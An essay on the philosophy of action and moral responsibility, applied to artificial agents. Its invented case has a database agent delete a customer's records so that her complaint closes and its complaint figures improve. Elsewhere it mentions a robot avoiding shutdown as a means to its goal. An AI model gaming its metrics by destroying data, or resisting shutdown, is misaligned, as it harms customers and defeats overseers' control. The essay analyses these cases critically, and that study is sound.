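The planning theory also offers a way to test the claim of the man at the pump that he was only doing his job. Suppose he had found that the poison had lost its strength. If he intended to poison the household, he would have needed to solve this problem and would have looked for more poison, whereas if he was telling the truth, he would have carried on pumping.

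### The missing agent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a standard theory on which mental states and events cause intentional actions. David Velleman objected in 1992 that this theory leaves out the agent. On the theory, a desire and a belief produce an intention, the intention produces a movement, and the person seems only to provide the place where this happens. Velleman called the problem one of "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind", as quoted in Hornsby's *Agency and Alienation* (2004).

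Velleman imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. He answers the friend's remarks more and more sharply until they part in anger. Later he realises that, before the meeting, old grievances had produced in him a resolution to end the friendship. His desires and beliefs had led to an intention, which shaped what he said, yet the words seem to have come from his resentment and not from him.

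Some philosophers respond with agent causation, the view that a person can cause an action without this reducing to one event causing another. Velleman does not share this view, but according to teaching notes from the University of Notre Dame, he thinks defenders of the standard theory underestimate its appeal. He proposed that the desire to act in accordance with reasons plays the agent's part by adding its force to whichever other motives seem to provide the best reasons. Frankfurt had earlier appealed to people's desires about which of their desires to act on.

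The main reply to Velleman is that nothing is missing. Davidson had already answered a similar complaint by A. I. Melden, who thought that if desires caused our conduct, we would be helpless victims of what went on inside us. Davidson saw no reason why people should be helpless when their own reasons cause them to act. A football team scores when its players pass and shoot, and the team contributes nothing beyond what the players do. Likewise, a person may act simply by having beliefs and desires that work together in the right way.

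This is a convincing reply to the general worry that causes leave no role for agents. It also means that nobody can dismiss an artificial agent merely because its workings are states that cause other states, since the same may be true of people. The quarrel between friends is harder to explain. A defender of the standard theory could say that the resolution caused the quarrel in the wrong way, perhaps because Velleman was unaware of it, but must then explain what the right way is, which Davidson could not do. Hornsby rejects the standard theory and would begin with the agent's place in the world instead of looking for the agent among mental events.

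### Excuses and exemptions

An action with several parts can go wrong in several ways. Austin (1956), in *A Plea for Excuses*, suggested studying excuses to identify these parts, because a breakdown often reveals how something normally works. He listed stages such as receiving information, appreciating the situation, planning, and controlling the execution. A general with excellent information and principles may still lose a battle because he fails to see how the principles apply to the facts.

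Austin distinguished justifying an action, which means accepting responsibility for it but denying that it was bad, from excusing it, which means admitting that it was bad but denying full responsibility. If you drop a tea tray, saying that you did it to prevent a furious argument is a justification, while saying that there was a wasp is an excuse.

Austin used an example of two donkeys in a field to distinguish a mistake from an accident, words people often use interchangeably. Suppose you decide to shoot your own donkey. If you have a false belief about which one is yours and kill the one you aim at, you have killed your neighbour's donkey by mistake. If you aim at your own but the animals move as you fire and the shot kills your neighbour's instead, you have killed it by accident.

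The table applies this approach to five common excuses.

| Excuse | What failed | Example | What might still deserve blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Execution: events departed from what the agent was trying to do | A waiter slips on a wet floor and drops a plate on a guest | Running with the plates |
| Mistake | Belief about the situation | A nurse gives the wrong drug because the bottle has the wrong label | Not making a routine check |
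| Unforeseen side effect | Foresight: the plan worked but had a further result | A gardener's weedkiller drains into a neighbour's pond and kills the fish | Not reading the instructions |
| Coercion | The available options: a threat left no reasonable alternative | A cashier hands over the money at gunpoint | Giving in to a trivial threat |
| Compulsion | Control over the choice: the agent could not resist an urge | A man with a severe compulsion washes his hands while a caller waits for urgent help | Taking a job that he knew he could not do safely |

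The last column matters because, as Austin observed, few excuses get anyone off completely. Clumsiness may be the best excuse for breaking a dish, but it is still a criticism. We also refuse some excuses. You may plead that you trod on a snail inadvertently, but if you tread on a baby, people will reply that you should have looked where you were going.

Coercion differs from the other excuses in the table because no part of the cashier's action failed. She knew what she was doing and carried out her intention. But because she was threatened, handing over the money no longer suggests that she is disloyal or greedy. The threat may also justify what she did, since it was probably the right choice.

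Compulsion is easy to confuse with weakness of will. Davidson described a weak-willed person as someone who intentionally does one thing while judging that another would be better, all things considered. A man who stays in bed when he thinks he should get up and help his wife acts against his own judgement, but he could have got up. He would have an excuse only if he had been unable to.

All five excuses leave the person's general standing as a responsible agent unchanged. *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* interprets Strawson as saying that such excuses correct our view of the will behind an act, as learning about the push did in Abegail's case.

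Strawson also described cases in which the problem lies with the agent, which philosophers now call exemptions. When someone has an excuse, according to the Open University guide to his essay, we excuse the action but not the agent. An exemption may be temporary, as when somebody has secretly drugged a normally responsible adult, or it may last as long as the agent's condition does, as with a young child. A three-year-old who smashes a vase out of spite has no excuse, since she did it on purpose and knew it would break, but we exempt her because of her age. Compulsion can be an excuse or an exemption, depending on whether it affects an isolated act or much of what a person does.

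Showing that behaviour has causes is not enough to excuse or exempt an agent. Strawson argued in *Freedom and Resentment* that even if earlier events determine everything people do, it does not follow that they never know what they are doing, or that they are all too immature or disturbed to be responsible. For the same reason, showing that a program determined a machine's output would not by itself excuse or exempt the machine.

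### An invented case: the deleted records

Suppose a company uses a software agent to look after its customer database. One morning, the staff find that all the records of a customer called Ruth Adeyemi are gone, and the logs show that they disappeared while the agent was working. Assume for the sake of argument that the agent has beliefs and intentions, and compare it with Colin, a human clerk who does the same job with the same tools.

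Perhaps the agent gave a command to delete an empty test account, and a fault in the database tool erased Adeyemi's records instead. If this happened to Colin, he would have deleted her records by accident. On Davidson's view, the deletion would still be something he did, just as alerting the prowler was something the man at the light switch did. But it would reveal nothing bad about Colin unless he had known the tool was unreliable and used it anyway. Otherwise, any blame would belong to someone else, such as a supplier who hadn't tested the tool.

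The tool might instead have worked perfectly, and the agent might have deleted the records because it believed they were duplicates. Colin would then have made a mistake. He would have intentionally deleted a file he took to be a spare copy, but not intentionally destroyed the only copy. How far this excuses him depends on how he came to believe the file was a spare. Two files with the same name, address and date of birth could mislead a careful person. If he had looked only at the surname, he would be to blame for carelessness, and more so if the file held something as important as medical information.

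In a third version, the database is failing and the agent restores it from last week's backup. It foresees that this will erase Adeyemi's records, which she supplied yesterday, but it does not aim to erase them. Colin could not plead ignorance. He could try to justify himself, and he might succeed if restoring the database at once was the only way to save the records of ten thousand other customers. If he could have copied Adeyemi's file first and didn't bother, he would show the same kind of indifference as the man at the pump who didn't care about the poison.

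Now suppose that Adeyemi has made a complaint, and that the company judges the agent by the number of complaints still open. The agent deletes her records because the system closes a complaint when it can no longer find the customer's file. The deletion is a chosen means. If Colin had done this, he would have sacrificed her interests to improve his own figures, and none of the excuses in the table would be available unless somebody had coerced him. Choosing deletion as a means is not always wrong. If Adeyemi had asked the company to erase her data, Colin could have deleted the same records to do as she asked, and nobody would have had grounds to object.

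The logs might not show whether the agent deleted the records as a means or only foresaw that they would be lost. One way to find out would be to restore them. A clerk who only wanted a working database would have no reason to object, but one who wanted the complaint closed would have to delete them again or find another method. The company could try the same test on the software agent. If the agent kept deleting the records, whatever obstacles the company put in its way, that would be good evidence that the deletion was part of a plan.

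An agent that planned the deletion might still not be to blame. If Colin were a gifted six-year-old, he might delete the file on purpose to make the complaint disappear, and adults would exempt him from blame although he had no excuse. The same could be true of a software agent that could choose the deletion as a means but not understand why Adeyemi's loss mattered.

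## Whether artificial agents have beliefs, desires and intentions

The comparison with Colin assumed that the software agent had beliefs and intentions. If it had none, it could not have deleted Ruth Adeyemi's records by mistake or as part of a plan, and an excuse would have nothing to correct. Philosophers disagree about whether current systems have such states. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the dispute to deep-seated disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, so better performance by these systems may not resolve it.

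### Keshet's argument from commitment

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility. The argument covers systems built on the transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models:

1. Moral responsibility requires commitment-bearing agency, in which actions express commitments that the agent can justify or repudiate.
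2. Commitment-bearing agency requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action, which means taking one's actions to be one's own.
3. This sort of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the capacity for self-attributed action, so they lack free will in this sense.
5. Transformer-based systems are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

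Keshet supports the first premise by comparing someone who deliberately deceives another person with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Only the deceiver's behaviour expresses a commitment to a course of action. For the second premise, Keshet uses the example of a promise. Someone who intends to keep a promise understands what she has committed herself to and can later recognise whether she has kept it. The third premise does not require an agent's will to be exempt from the laws of nature, so a compatibilist could accept it.

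In philosophy, "intentionality" means aboutness, so beliefs about the weather and fears of spiders have it, as well as intentions. Keshet distinguishes intrinsic from derived intentionality. When someone sees a dog in a yard and thinks that there is a dog there, the thought has intrinsic intentionality, because it is about the dog however anyone else interprets it. If there were no dog, the person would be mistaken. A thermometer that shows 22°C has derived intentionality. It seems to be about something only because people designed it to show the temperature and read it that way. If the figure is wrong, the thermometer is malfunctioning, but it has not made a mistake.

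Keshet puts language models in the same class as the thermometer. Training rewards them for capturing statistical patterns in text, whether or not the text is true. The words they learn from are connected only to other words, and models that also process images still rely mainly on text. Keshet thinks intermediate reasoning does not change this, because a model produces those steps in the same way as any other text. A model also has no single standpoint from which to endorse or disown what it produces. In one conversation it may produce the claim that people ought to keep their promises, and in another a defense of breaking them.

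This last example is weak evidence, since people also contradict themselves, often without noticing. The general claim about self-attribution depends partly on experiments that test whether models can detect their own internal states. The claim about intentionality depends on what makes a state of a brain or machine about something.

### What makes a state about something

Naturalistic theories answer that question with physical facts, such as what causes a state, what it causes and how it came to exist, and they require no interpreter. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, take five conditions from these theories and argue that language models meet them all. The state must carry information about the world, affect what the system does and take part in processing that resembles ordinary reasoning. Its structure should mirror the structure of what it represents, and it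 should have arisen through some process of selection.

Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues (2023) trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It learned to produce legal moves without being given the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then examined its activations, the temporary numbers that a network computes as it processes an input. They trained a probe, a separate program, to predict from the activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

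A probe can find information that the model never uses. To rule this out, the researchers edited the activations to match a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. They also left all games with one of the four possible opening moves out of a model's training data, and the model played equally well in those games. Goldstein and Levinstein report later evidence that Othello-GPT gets from board positions to moves using thousands of narrow rules, which looks less like reasoning than using a few general principles would. This counts against the third condition more than the others.

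The condition about selection bears most directly on the thermometer. On teleosemantic theories, what a state represents depends on its function. Evolution favoured toads with perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, because those toads caught more flies. If such a state occurs when no such object is there, the toad has misrepresented its surroundings, whatever any observer thinks. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training similarly gives functions to a model's internal states, by preserving the weights that reduce errors.

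Keshet could reply that people chose the training goal, so any resulting function still derives from them. But shepherds chose which sheepdogs to breed, and a sheepdog's perception of a sheep doesn't get its meaning from a shepherd's interpretation. People also decided what the thermometer's reading means, whereas researchers had to discover what Othello-GPT's activations tracked.

Causes can connect a model to the world even if it has only processed text. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes the model. A thing need not even directly cause its representation. A barometer can represent a coming storm because falling air pressure causes both the storm and the reading. Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, is more cautious. In an abstract on his PhilPeople page, he calls it a live possibility that text-only models represent the real world through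 structure that matches it, but says that researchers must first rule out more modest interpretations. For example, a state that seems to represent Paris might only represent how people use the word "Paris".

Keshet anticipates the appeal to function and replies that the right functional organisation does not make a state meaningful for the system itself. This extra requirement is unclear. If the system must use the state to guide its own behaviour, Othello-GPT seems to meet the requirement. If the system must have a felt understanding, Keshet needs a further premise that responsibility requires phenomenal consciousness. Without such a premise, Keshet has not shown that language models lack intrinsic intentionality.

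### Training on sampled text

Keshet also writes that sampling plays no part in training, because a model learns to predict each word from the preceding words of a human text and not from its own output. That is true of pretraining, but in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own sampled attempts. An attempt to repair software, for example, may score well because the software then passes its tests. Such training favours outputs for their effects and not only for their resemblance to human writing.

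This omission weakens Keshet's case for the fourth premise, but correcting it does not prove that models make commitments. Menace, the matchbox machine that plays noughts and crosses, also draws its moves at random and changes according to the results of its games.

After a language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, separate software picks one, a step called sampling. If it picks at random, the same request can produce different replies. Keshet rightly says that this variation does not amount to choice. A roulette wheel does not choose the number it stops on, even though it could have stopped on another.

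But randomness does not rule out choice either. Developers can set the software to always pick the most probable word, which removes the randomness without changing the model's own computation. If that computation involves anything like weighing alternatives, it does so with or without the randomness.

Suppose the traveller who found two trains equally attractive tosses a coin to choose between them. Her deliberation has already excluded a third train that would arrive after her meeting. Once the coin has landed, she forms an intention and plans around it. An artificial agent might similarly give almost equal probabilities to emailing a customer and telephoning her, and a negligible probability to deleting her records. The random draw then decides only between the email and the call. If the draw selects the email, and the agent goes on to look up her address and write the message, it is carrying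 through a course of action that the draw started. Whether the agent has an intention depends on how it narrowed the options and what it does after the draw.

### Beliefs and desires

A system could represent a board without believing or wanting anything. Beliefs ordinarily combine with desires to produce action, as in Davidson's example of the man who flips a switch. Goldstein and Levinstein consider two views of what it takes to have beliefs and desires. Interpretationists hold that a system has them if its behaviour is complex enough and they best explain it. Representationalists hold that the system must also have internal states that represent things and play the right causal role.

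There is some evidence that models have belief-like states. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast episode *#26 Iwan Williams*, Williams describes research in which true and false statements produced distinguishable patterns inside a model. When researchers shifted the pattern for a true statement towards the region associated with falsehood, the model answered as though the statement were false. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes conditions that a state must meet to count as belief-like. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Herrmann and Levinstein consider the evidence for beliefs in models inconclusive.

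One objection comes from Grace Helton's view that believing something requires being able to give it up in the face of strong contrary evidence. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it may seem unable to do this. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that it can still respond to new information in the text it is given. A software agent that reads an error message and stops treating a file as intact meets Helton's condition at least for that session, even if its weights still encode an outdated fact.

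A model might also represent somebody else's mental states without having them, as a biographer can describe Napoleon's ambitions without sharing them. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that language models infer the beliefs and goals of whoever is likely to have written a text. These representations can influence what the model writes next, much as an author's intentions influence what the author writes. In a story, a villain's goal affects only the villain's part. But if a scaffold carries out the model's text as commands, a represented goal can help cause a real deletion. A biographer has other goals that explain why he writes about Napoleon. If a model has no goals apart from those of the characters it represents, it is harder to say that the goals belong only to the characters.

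Software agents provide the best behavioural evidence of desires and intentions. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that coding agents divide a large task into smaller ones, write and test code, and change their approach when something fails. Many write out a plan and follow it. An interpretationist could naturally say that such an agent wants to satisfy the user and has beliefs about the state of the code.

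However, Goldstein and Levinstein give several reasons to hesitate. Users set the agents' goals, and an agent often starts each session with no memory of the last. The training that developers use to shape a model's conduct may leave it with a mix of tendencies and no clear order of priority. A small change in the wording of a request can also produce very different behaviour. They consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires.

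The weakest of these objections is that the agent's goals come from someone else. Colin's employer tells him which records to update, and he still intends to update them. Instability is harder to dismiss. One response is that each session produces a different agent with its own beliefs and desires. That would preserve intentions within a session, but it would make blame difficult, because the agent that deleted the records might no longer exist when Adeyemi complained. Another response is that the varied behaviour might all serve a stable goal, such as pleasing the user. But almost any reply could be an attempt to please somebody, so this explanation would be informative only if it ruled something out. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world, but leave open whether they have desires and intentions.

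### Degrees of agency

Some philosophers think that simpler learning systems already act for reasons. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung reports Butlin's argument about model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system represents what its actions lead to and how valuable the results are. Suppose a warehouse robot represents that turning left leads to a charging point and that reaching the charging point is valuable. It compares this with its other options and turns left. Butlin argues that the robot acts for a reason because it acts on facts that count in favour of its action, given its goals.

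A different robot might only have learned that turning left usually works. If both learned that the charging point had broken, the first could change its route immediately, while the second might keep turning left until experience had weakened the habit. Dung accepts that this difference matters, but calls the first robot's ability goal-directed control and thinks that acting for reasons may require more. Parts of the human brain also calculate the likely results of movements, but a person may be unable to reflect on or consciously experience those calculations. Dung suggests that a system acts intentionally if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them. This condition is demanding, and Dung leaves open whether a system could act intentionally without meeting it.

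Dung scores systems on five dimensions instead of looking for one property that divides agents from everything else. The table shows how these dimensions apply to the agent in charge of Adeyemi's records.

| Dimension | What Dung measures | The agent that deleted the records |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states in varied situations and, at a higher level, comparing the expected value of outcomes | At least some, if it keeps reducing open complaints when circumstances change |
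| Autonomy | Starting to act without a prompt, and relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge | Mixed: it learned much of what it does, but somebody had to set it going |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else's help | Some: its commands erase real records, though only inside a computer |
| Planning | A learned sensitivity to what is useful as a means, and the ability to plan far ahead | Some, if it chose deletion as a means |
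| Intentionality | Having beliefs and reflecting on one's reasons | Disputed |

A system can improve on one dimension without improving on another. Dung scored chatbots poorly on efficacy because they only gave people text to read. Giving the same model access to a database immediately raises its efficacy and makes it more dangerous. But the model gains no new ability to reflect on its reasons, so it is no better a candidate for blame.

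Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI systems have even basic agency. They contrast these systems with a bacterium, which continually adjusts to its surroundings to survive. They argue that AI systems pursue objectives that people set in advance and cannot move beyond the limits of their design and training. The systems' apparent goals come from that design, much as a robot's gesture may look intentional because an engineer designed it to.

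If this argument rests on goals being preset, it proves too much, because a bacterium did not choose to pursue survival either. Formosa and colleagues could better argue that a bacterium's activity keeps it in existence, so things can go well or badly for it, whereas a software agent can fail at every task and remain exactly as it was. This difference might matter for whether a system has interests, but it is less clear that intentions require self-maintenance. People can intend things that do nothing to keep them alive, and a soldier may intend to die for a cause.

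Formosa and colleagues also describe language models as mechanically reactive and unable to adapt to new contexts. That description fits a chatbot that answers isolated questions better than it fits a coding agent that runs a test, reads the result and tries another repair. They do allow that a future system might achieve a limited form of moral agency without consciousness.

### States that resemble intentions

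Most research on the minds of language models has concerned beliefs or knowledge. Williams's paper "Intention-like representations in language models?" examines intentions directly, using five features that philosophers associate with them:

- **Directive function:** an intention serves to change the world to fit its content, whereas a belief serves to fit the world. If you believe there is beer in the fridge and find none, you should drop the belief. If you intend there to be beer in the fridge, you should buy some.
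- **Distality:** people can intend to click their fingers now or to retire in thirty years.
- **Abstraction:** a dancer may intend an exact movement, while someone who intends to find a well-paid job leaves most of the details open.
- **Commitment:** an intention settles on one option among several, and people do not usually reconsider it without a reason.
- **Planning:** an intention leads the agent to look for means and to reject other intentions that conflict with it.

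The last two features come largely from Bratman. Williams does not treat the list as a definition, since a state could have some of the features but not others.

Williams's first candidate is the function vector, a pattern of activations associated with a task. If you give a model the pairs "rich, poor" and "young, old" followed by the word "up", it will probably answer "down". Todd and colleagues found a pattern inside the model that helps it to produce opposites. When they inserted this pattern while the model processed the word "common", with no examples or instructions, the model produced "rare". They also found patterns for other tasks, such as translating English words into Spanish. A function vector therefore specifies a general kind of output and helps to bring it about, as an abstract intention would.

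The second candidate comes from research that Anthropic published in 2025 on its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model a line of verse, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They wanted to know whether it had chosen the last word in advance or had only found a rhyme when it got there. A representation of "rabbit" became active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. This representation made "rabbit" more likely to appear and influenced the words leading up to it. When the researchers suppressed it, the model became unlikely to end the line with "rabbit".

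This is fairly strong evidence of planning, as Williams told the AITEC Philosophy Podcast. A representation of the need for a rhyme activated representations of suitable words, similar to how an intention to reach an end leads someone to consider means. The evidence is weakest for commitment, because representations of other possible endings were active at the same time as "rabbit" and also influenced the line. The model was biased towards one ending, but the others were still possible, whereas an intention would have ruled them out.

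Whether these representations have a directive function may depend on how developers trained the model. In pretraining, the model only predicts text that others wrote, so a representation that steers its later output may be a by-product of something useful for prediction. If the model also had to generate text during training, as in reinforcement learning, training could have preserved the representation because of what it led the model to write. The same representation may also be active while the model is only processing a user's request, and Williams suggests that its role may be descriptive at that stage and directive later.

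The overall result is mixed, according to the abstract on PhilPeople. Williams, Rajcic and colleagues are more confident in another abstract there, concluding that all three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought necessary for being an artist may arise in at least some generative AI models.

Researchers have begun to look for goals in agents, as well as plans. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a test in which an agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal. The researchers varied the size of the grid and the number of obstacles, then compared the agent's choices with the best possible ones. The agent did worse as the task became harder, but coped well with changes that left the difficulty the same. The researchers also trained probes to reconstruct the contents of each cell from the model's activations. Overall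 accuracy was about 39% for a simple linear probe and about 70% for a more complex one.

The higher figure suggests that the model had a rough map, but a complex probe can reconstruct more of the grid on its own, so the result would be more convincing if editing the map changed the route. A map that marks the goal also doesn't amount to an intention to go there, since a spectator could have the same map. The fact that the agent kept heading for the goal across different grids is better evidence that it was pursuing that goal.

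Commitment may also be easier to find in a whole agent than in a single line of verse. A coding agent's written plan stays in its record, where it can shape hundreds of later steps. A tester could check whether the plan works like an intention by offering the agent a slightly quicker alternative halfway through, or by making a new request that conflicts with the plan. An agent that abandoned its plan at every trivial change of wording would not be committed to it. But an agent would show much of what Bratman described if it kept to its plan, looked for another means when a step failed, and reconsidered when given a good reason. Testers would still need to check that the written plan actually guided the agent, because models increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down, so what they do write is incomplete evidence.

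### A causal definition of intention

Even if an agent has intentions, it can be hard to tell which results of an action it intended. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Roughly, an agent intended to cause an outcome by its action if another action would have been at least as good for the agent as the one it took, had that other action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome.

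In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. To add some numbers, suppose the insurance money is worth 10 units to Bob and the garage is worth 4. He also mildly prefers that Alice keep her car, so its destruction lowers the value of the outcome for him by 1. The fire then gives him 10 − 4 − 1 = 5, and doing nothing gives him 0.

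- **The insurance money:** if Bob received the money even when he did nothing, doing nothing would be worth 10. This is more than 5, so he would have no reason to start the fire. He intended to get the money.
- **Alice's car:** if the car were destroyed even when he did nothing, doing nothing would be worth −1. This is less than 5, so he would still start the fire. Destroying the car was a side effect.

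If Bob were guaranteed both outcomes, doing nothing would be worth 9, which again is more than 5. The definition includes only outcomes needed to make the alternative good enough, so that the car does not count as intended merely because it is paired with the money. It still allows for several reasons for one action. Someone might give to charity only because she values helping people, impressing her friends and paying less tax, when no one of these would have been enough alone. She intends all three, but not the newsletter she receives as a result.

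The definition also counts the steps towards a goal as intended. If a robot needs to get beans and avoid being switched off in order to fetch coffee, it intends both, because it would skip either step if its result were already guaranteed. Bob's case shows that the definition does not measure blame. He did not intend to destroy the car, but he knowingly sacrificed it for money.

Nobody can directly observe what an artificial agent values, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test, in which an experimenter guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent changes course. They apply it to an agent that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When those researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still went to the end, so getting the coin was not, on its own, its reason for going there. An agent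 trained with coins in varied places did change its route to collect them. In the case of the deleted records, the company could close Adeyemi's complaint by hand and see whether the agent still tried to delete her file.

The test can mislead when the experimenter changes more than the outcome. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, the model refused. Taken literally, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make the explosive. A more likely explanation is that the extra sentence made the subject of the instructions more obvious.

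By this test, very simple systems also have intentions. A thermostat turns off the heating once the room is warm, so it would count as intending to warm the room. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say it is more appropriate for systems that more closely resemble a rational agent. They prove that it agrees with their original definition if an agent always makes the best choice, however its surroundings change, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Real agents at best come close to meeting these conditions.

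Neither version explains what makes something a choice. Davidson's climber wanted to be rid of the weight on his rope, and holding on would have been just as good for him if it had been guaranteed to achieve this too. If we treated the loosening of his grip as a decision, the definition would imply that he let go in order to be rid of the weight. That is false, because his nerve failed before he decided anything. Anyone who applies the definition to a machine therefore already needs grounds for thinking that the machine's output was a decision.

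## Acting for a moral reason

An agent can intentionally do the right thing without doing it for a moral reason. The University of Notre Dame's *Do Your Duty* discusses Immanuel Kant's example of a shopkeeper who could overcharge an inexperienced customer but charges everyone the same price. Kant thought this didn't show that the shopkeeper acts from honesty, because a fixed price is also good business where there is a lot of trade.

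We could learn more about the shopkeeper's motives by changing the circumstances. Suppose a tourist who will never return holds out a handful of unfamiliar coins, and nobody else is in the shop. If the shopkeeper takes too many, he was probably honest before because it was profitable. If he takes the right amount, he has some other reason. Kant wanted that reason to be duty, and noticed that this motive is much harder to detect in people who also enjoy doing what duty requires. One can distinguish moral reasons from other reasons, as Kant did, without agreeing with him about duty. A shopkeeper who thinks it would be mean to exploit a stranger's confusion also acts for a moral reason.

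A software agent that handles refunds might likewise treat customers fairly because unfairness would wrong them, or only to keep complaints down. The fact that training rewarded the agent for fairness does not show that it is like the self-interested shopkeeper. A shopkeeper whose parents praised him for honesty as a boy may still be honest when it costs him money.

### Receptivity and reactivity

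John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the idea of responding to reasons into a detailed account of the control condition. As a first approximation, *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (Fischer and Ravizza 1998) suggests that an agent has the right kind of control when the action comes from the agent's own "weakly reasons-responsive mechanism". A mechanism is whatever kind of process leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation or an irresistible urge. Whether the mechanism is the agent's own depends partly on the agent's history.

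Responding to reasons involves receptivity, the ability to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the ability to choose and act in line with them. Suppose a friend offers Priya a concert ticket for an evening when she has promised to feed her neighbour's cat. If she sees that her promise counts against going, she is receptive to that reason, and if she therefore declines the ticket, she also reacts to it.

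To be responsible, an agent need not recognise and act on every sufficient reason. Someone who knowingly does wrong has failed to act on a sufficient reason, so this standard would excuse every knowing wrongdoer. But it is not enough that the agent would recognise and act on a sufficient reason in some possible situation. Suppose a man would burn down a barn whatever anyone told him about the animals inside, but would stop if he learned that the barn had once been green. He responds to that fact, but he seems too disturbed to be responsible.

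Fischer and Ravizza set a moderate standard that is stricter about receptivity than about reactivity. The agent must be regularly receptive, meaning that the reasons it would recognise must form an understandable pattern and fit the facts. Someone who would turn down a concert ticket at £500 because of the price, but would see no objection to paying £600, lacks such a pattern. Some of the reasons must also be moral, which excludes a clever animal that responds only to food and threats. Reactivity requires only that the same process would lead the agent to act on a sufficient reason, moral or not, in at least one possible situation.

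The asymmetry rests on Fischer and Ravizza's claim that a process that can react to one sufficient reason to do otherwise can react to any. If they are right, a person who ignores a reason cannot excuse herself by saying she was unable to act on it. Recognizing one kind of reason, however, does not guarantee recognizing another, since someone may understand financial reasons perfectly and fail to recognize moral ones. Alfred Mele challenged the claim about reactivity with the case of a man who is too afraid to leave his house, even for a wedding next door, but would run outside if the house caught fire. His reaction to a fire hardly shows that he could have gone to the wedding. This serious objection suggests that an account of control should consider how strong a reason has to be before the agent reacts.

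### Why the account is compatible with determinism

Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. It implies that if Priya goes to the concert, nothing else could have happened given exactly that past. Fischer and Ravizza's test concerns what the same process would have led her to do if her reasons had been different. If the neighbour had told her that the cat needed medicine, she might have stayed at home. Both claims can be true. For example, a chess program that always makes the same move in the same position will still make a different move when its queen is under attack.

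Some philosophers object that this is irrelevant, because Priya needed to be able to do otherwise in her actual situation. Fischer and Ravizza deny that responsibility requires this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places them among the compatibilists who see no connection between responsible agency and the freedom to do otherwise. They rely on a type of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. A surgeon secretly implants a device in a voter's brain that will make him vote for the first candidate if he shows any sign of choosing the second. The voter compares their policies and picks the first candidate, so the device never intervenes. He could not have voted differently, yet the vote seems entirely his responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza explain this by the fact that the vote came from his ordinary deliberation, which responds to reasons. He would not have been responsible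 if the device had produced the same vote.

People who think determinism rules out responsibility can reply that the voter's deliberation resulted from events before his birth. That objection applies to humans as much as to machines. If Fischer and Ravizza are right, though, an artificial agent does not fail the control condition merely because its program and input determined what it did.

### A hundred invented cases

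An agent's receptivity to moral reasons can differ from its reactivity to them, as a hypothetical test with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose testers give each of four delivery-planning agents 100 varied tasks, each with an added moral reason strong enough to make the agent's cheapest plan wrong. In one task, for example, that plan would delay a parcel containing a patient's insulin. The testers record how often each agent recognises the added reason (receptivity) and how often it changes its plan because of it (reactivity).

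| Agent | Recognises the reason | Changes its plan | What the moderate standard implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 of 100 | 85 of 100 | Meets it |
| B | 92 of 100 | 4 of 100 | Meets it, though the agent usually does wrong |
| C | 15 of 100, with no pattern | 15 of 100 | Fails, because its receptivity is too patchy |
| D | 92 of 100 | 0 of 100 | Meets it only if some other reason, such as a fine, would change the plan |

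Agent B behaves worse than Agent C and is the better candidate for blame, because it knowingly sends out the wrong plan 88 times. Agent C acts on every reason it recognises but misses most of them. Anyone who shares Mele's worry will be less sure about Agent B, because four changes in a hundred might only show that it reacts to extreme cases.

A fifth agent might change its plan in 85 cases but recognise the moral reason in only 20. It could have learned to avoid delaying any parcel from a pharmacy, because pharmacies pay penalties for late delivery. Counting good outcomes would not distinguish it from Agent A, but in most cases it would resemble the shopkeeper who is honest for the sake of trade. The testers could look for the difference by including some pharmacy parcels that contain only shampoo, and some urgent medicines sent by a neighbour in a plain box.

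### Noticing, weighing and understanding

Semler's account of moral agency makes finer distinctions. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three components:

- **Sensitivity to ethical considerations:** the agent can pick out the features of a situation that matter morally.
- **Recognition of moral reasons as reasons:** the agent treats those features as counting for or against what it might do.
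- **Regulative control:** the agent can weigh competing reasons and change its decision accordingly, and would decide differently if different reasons were present.

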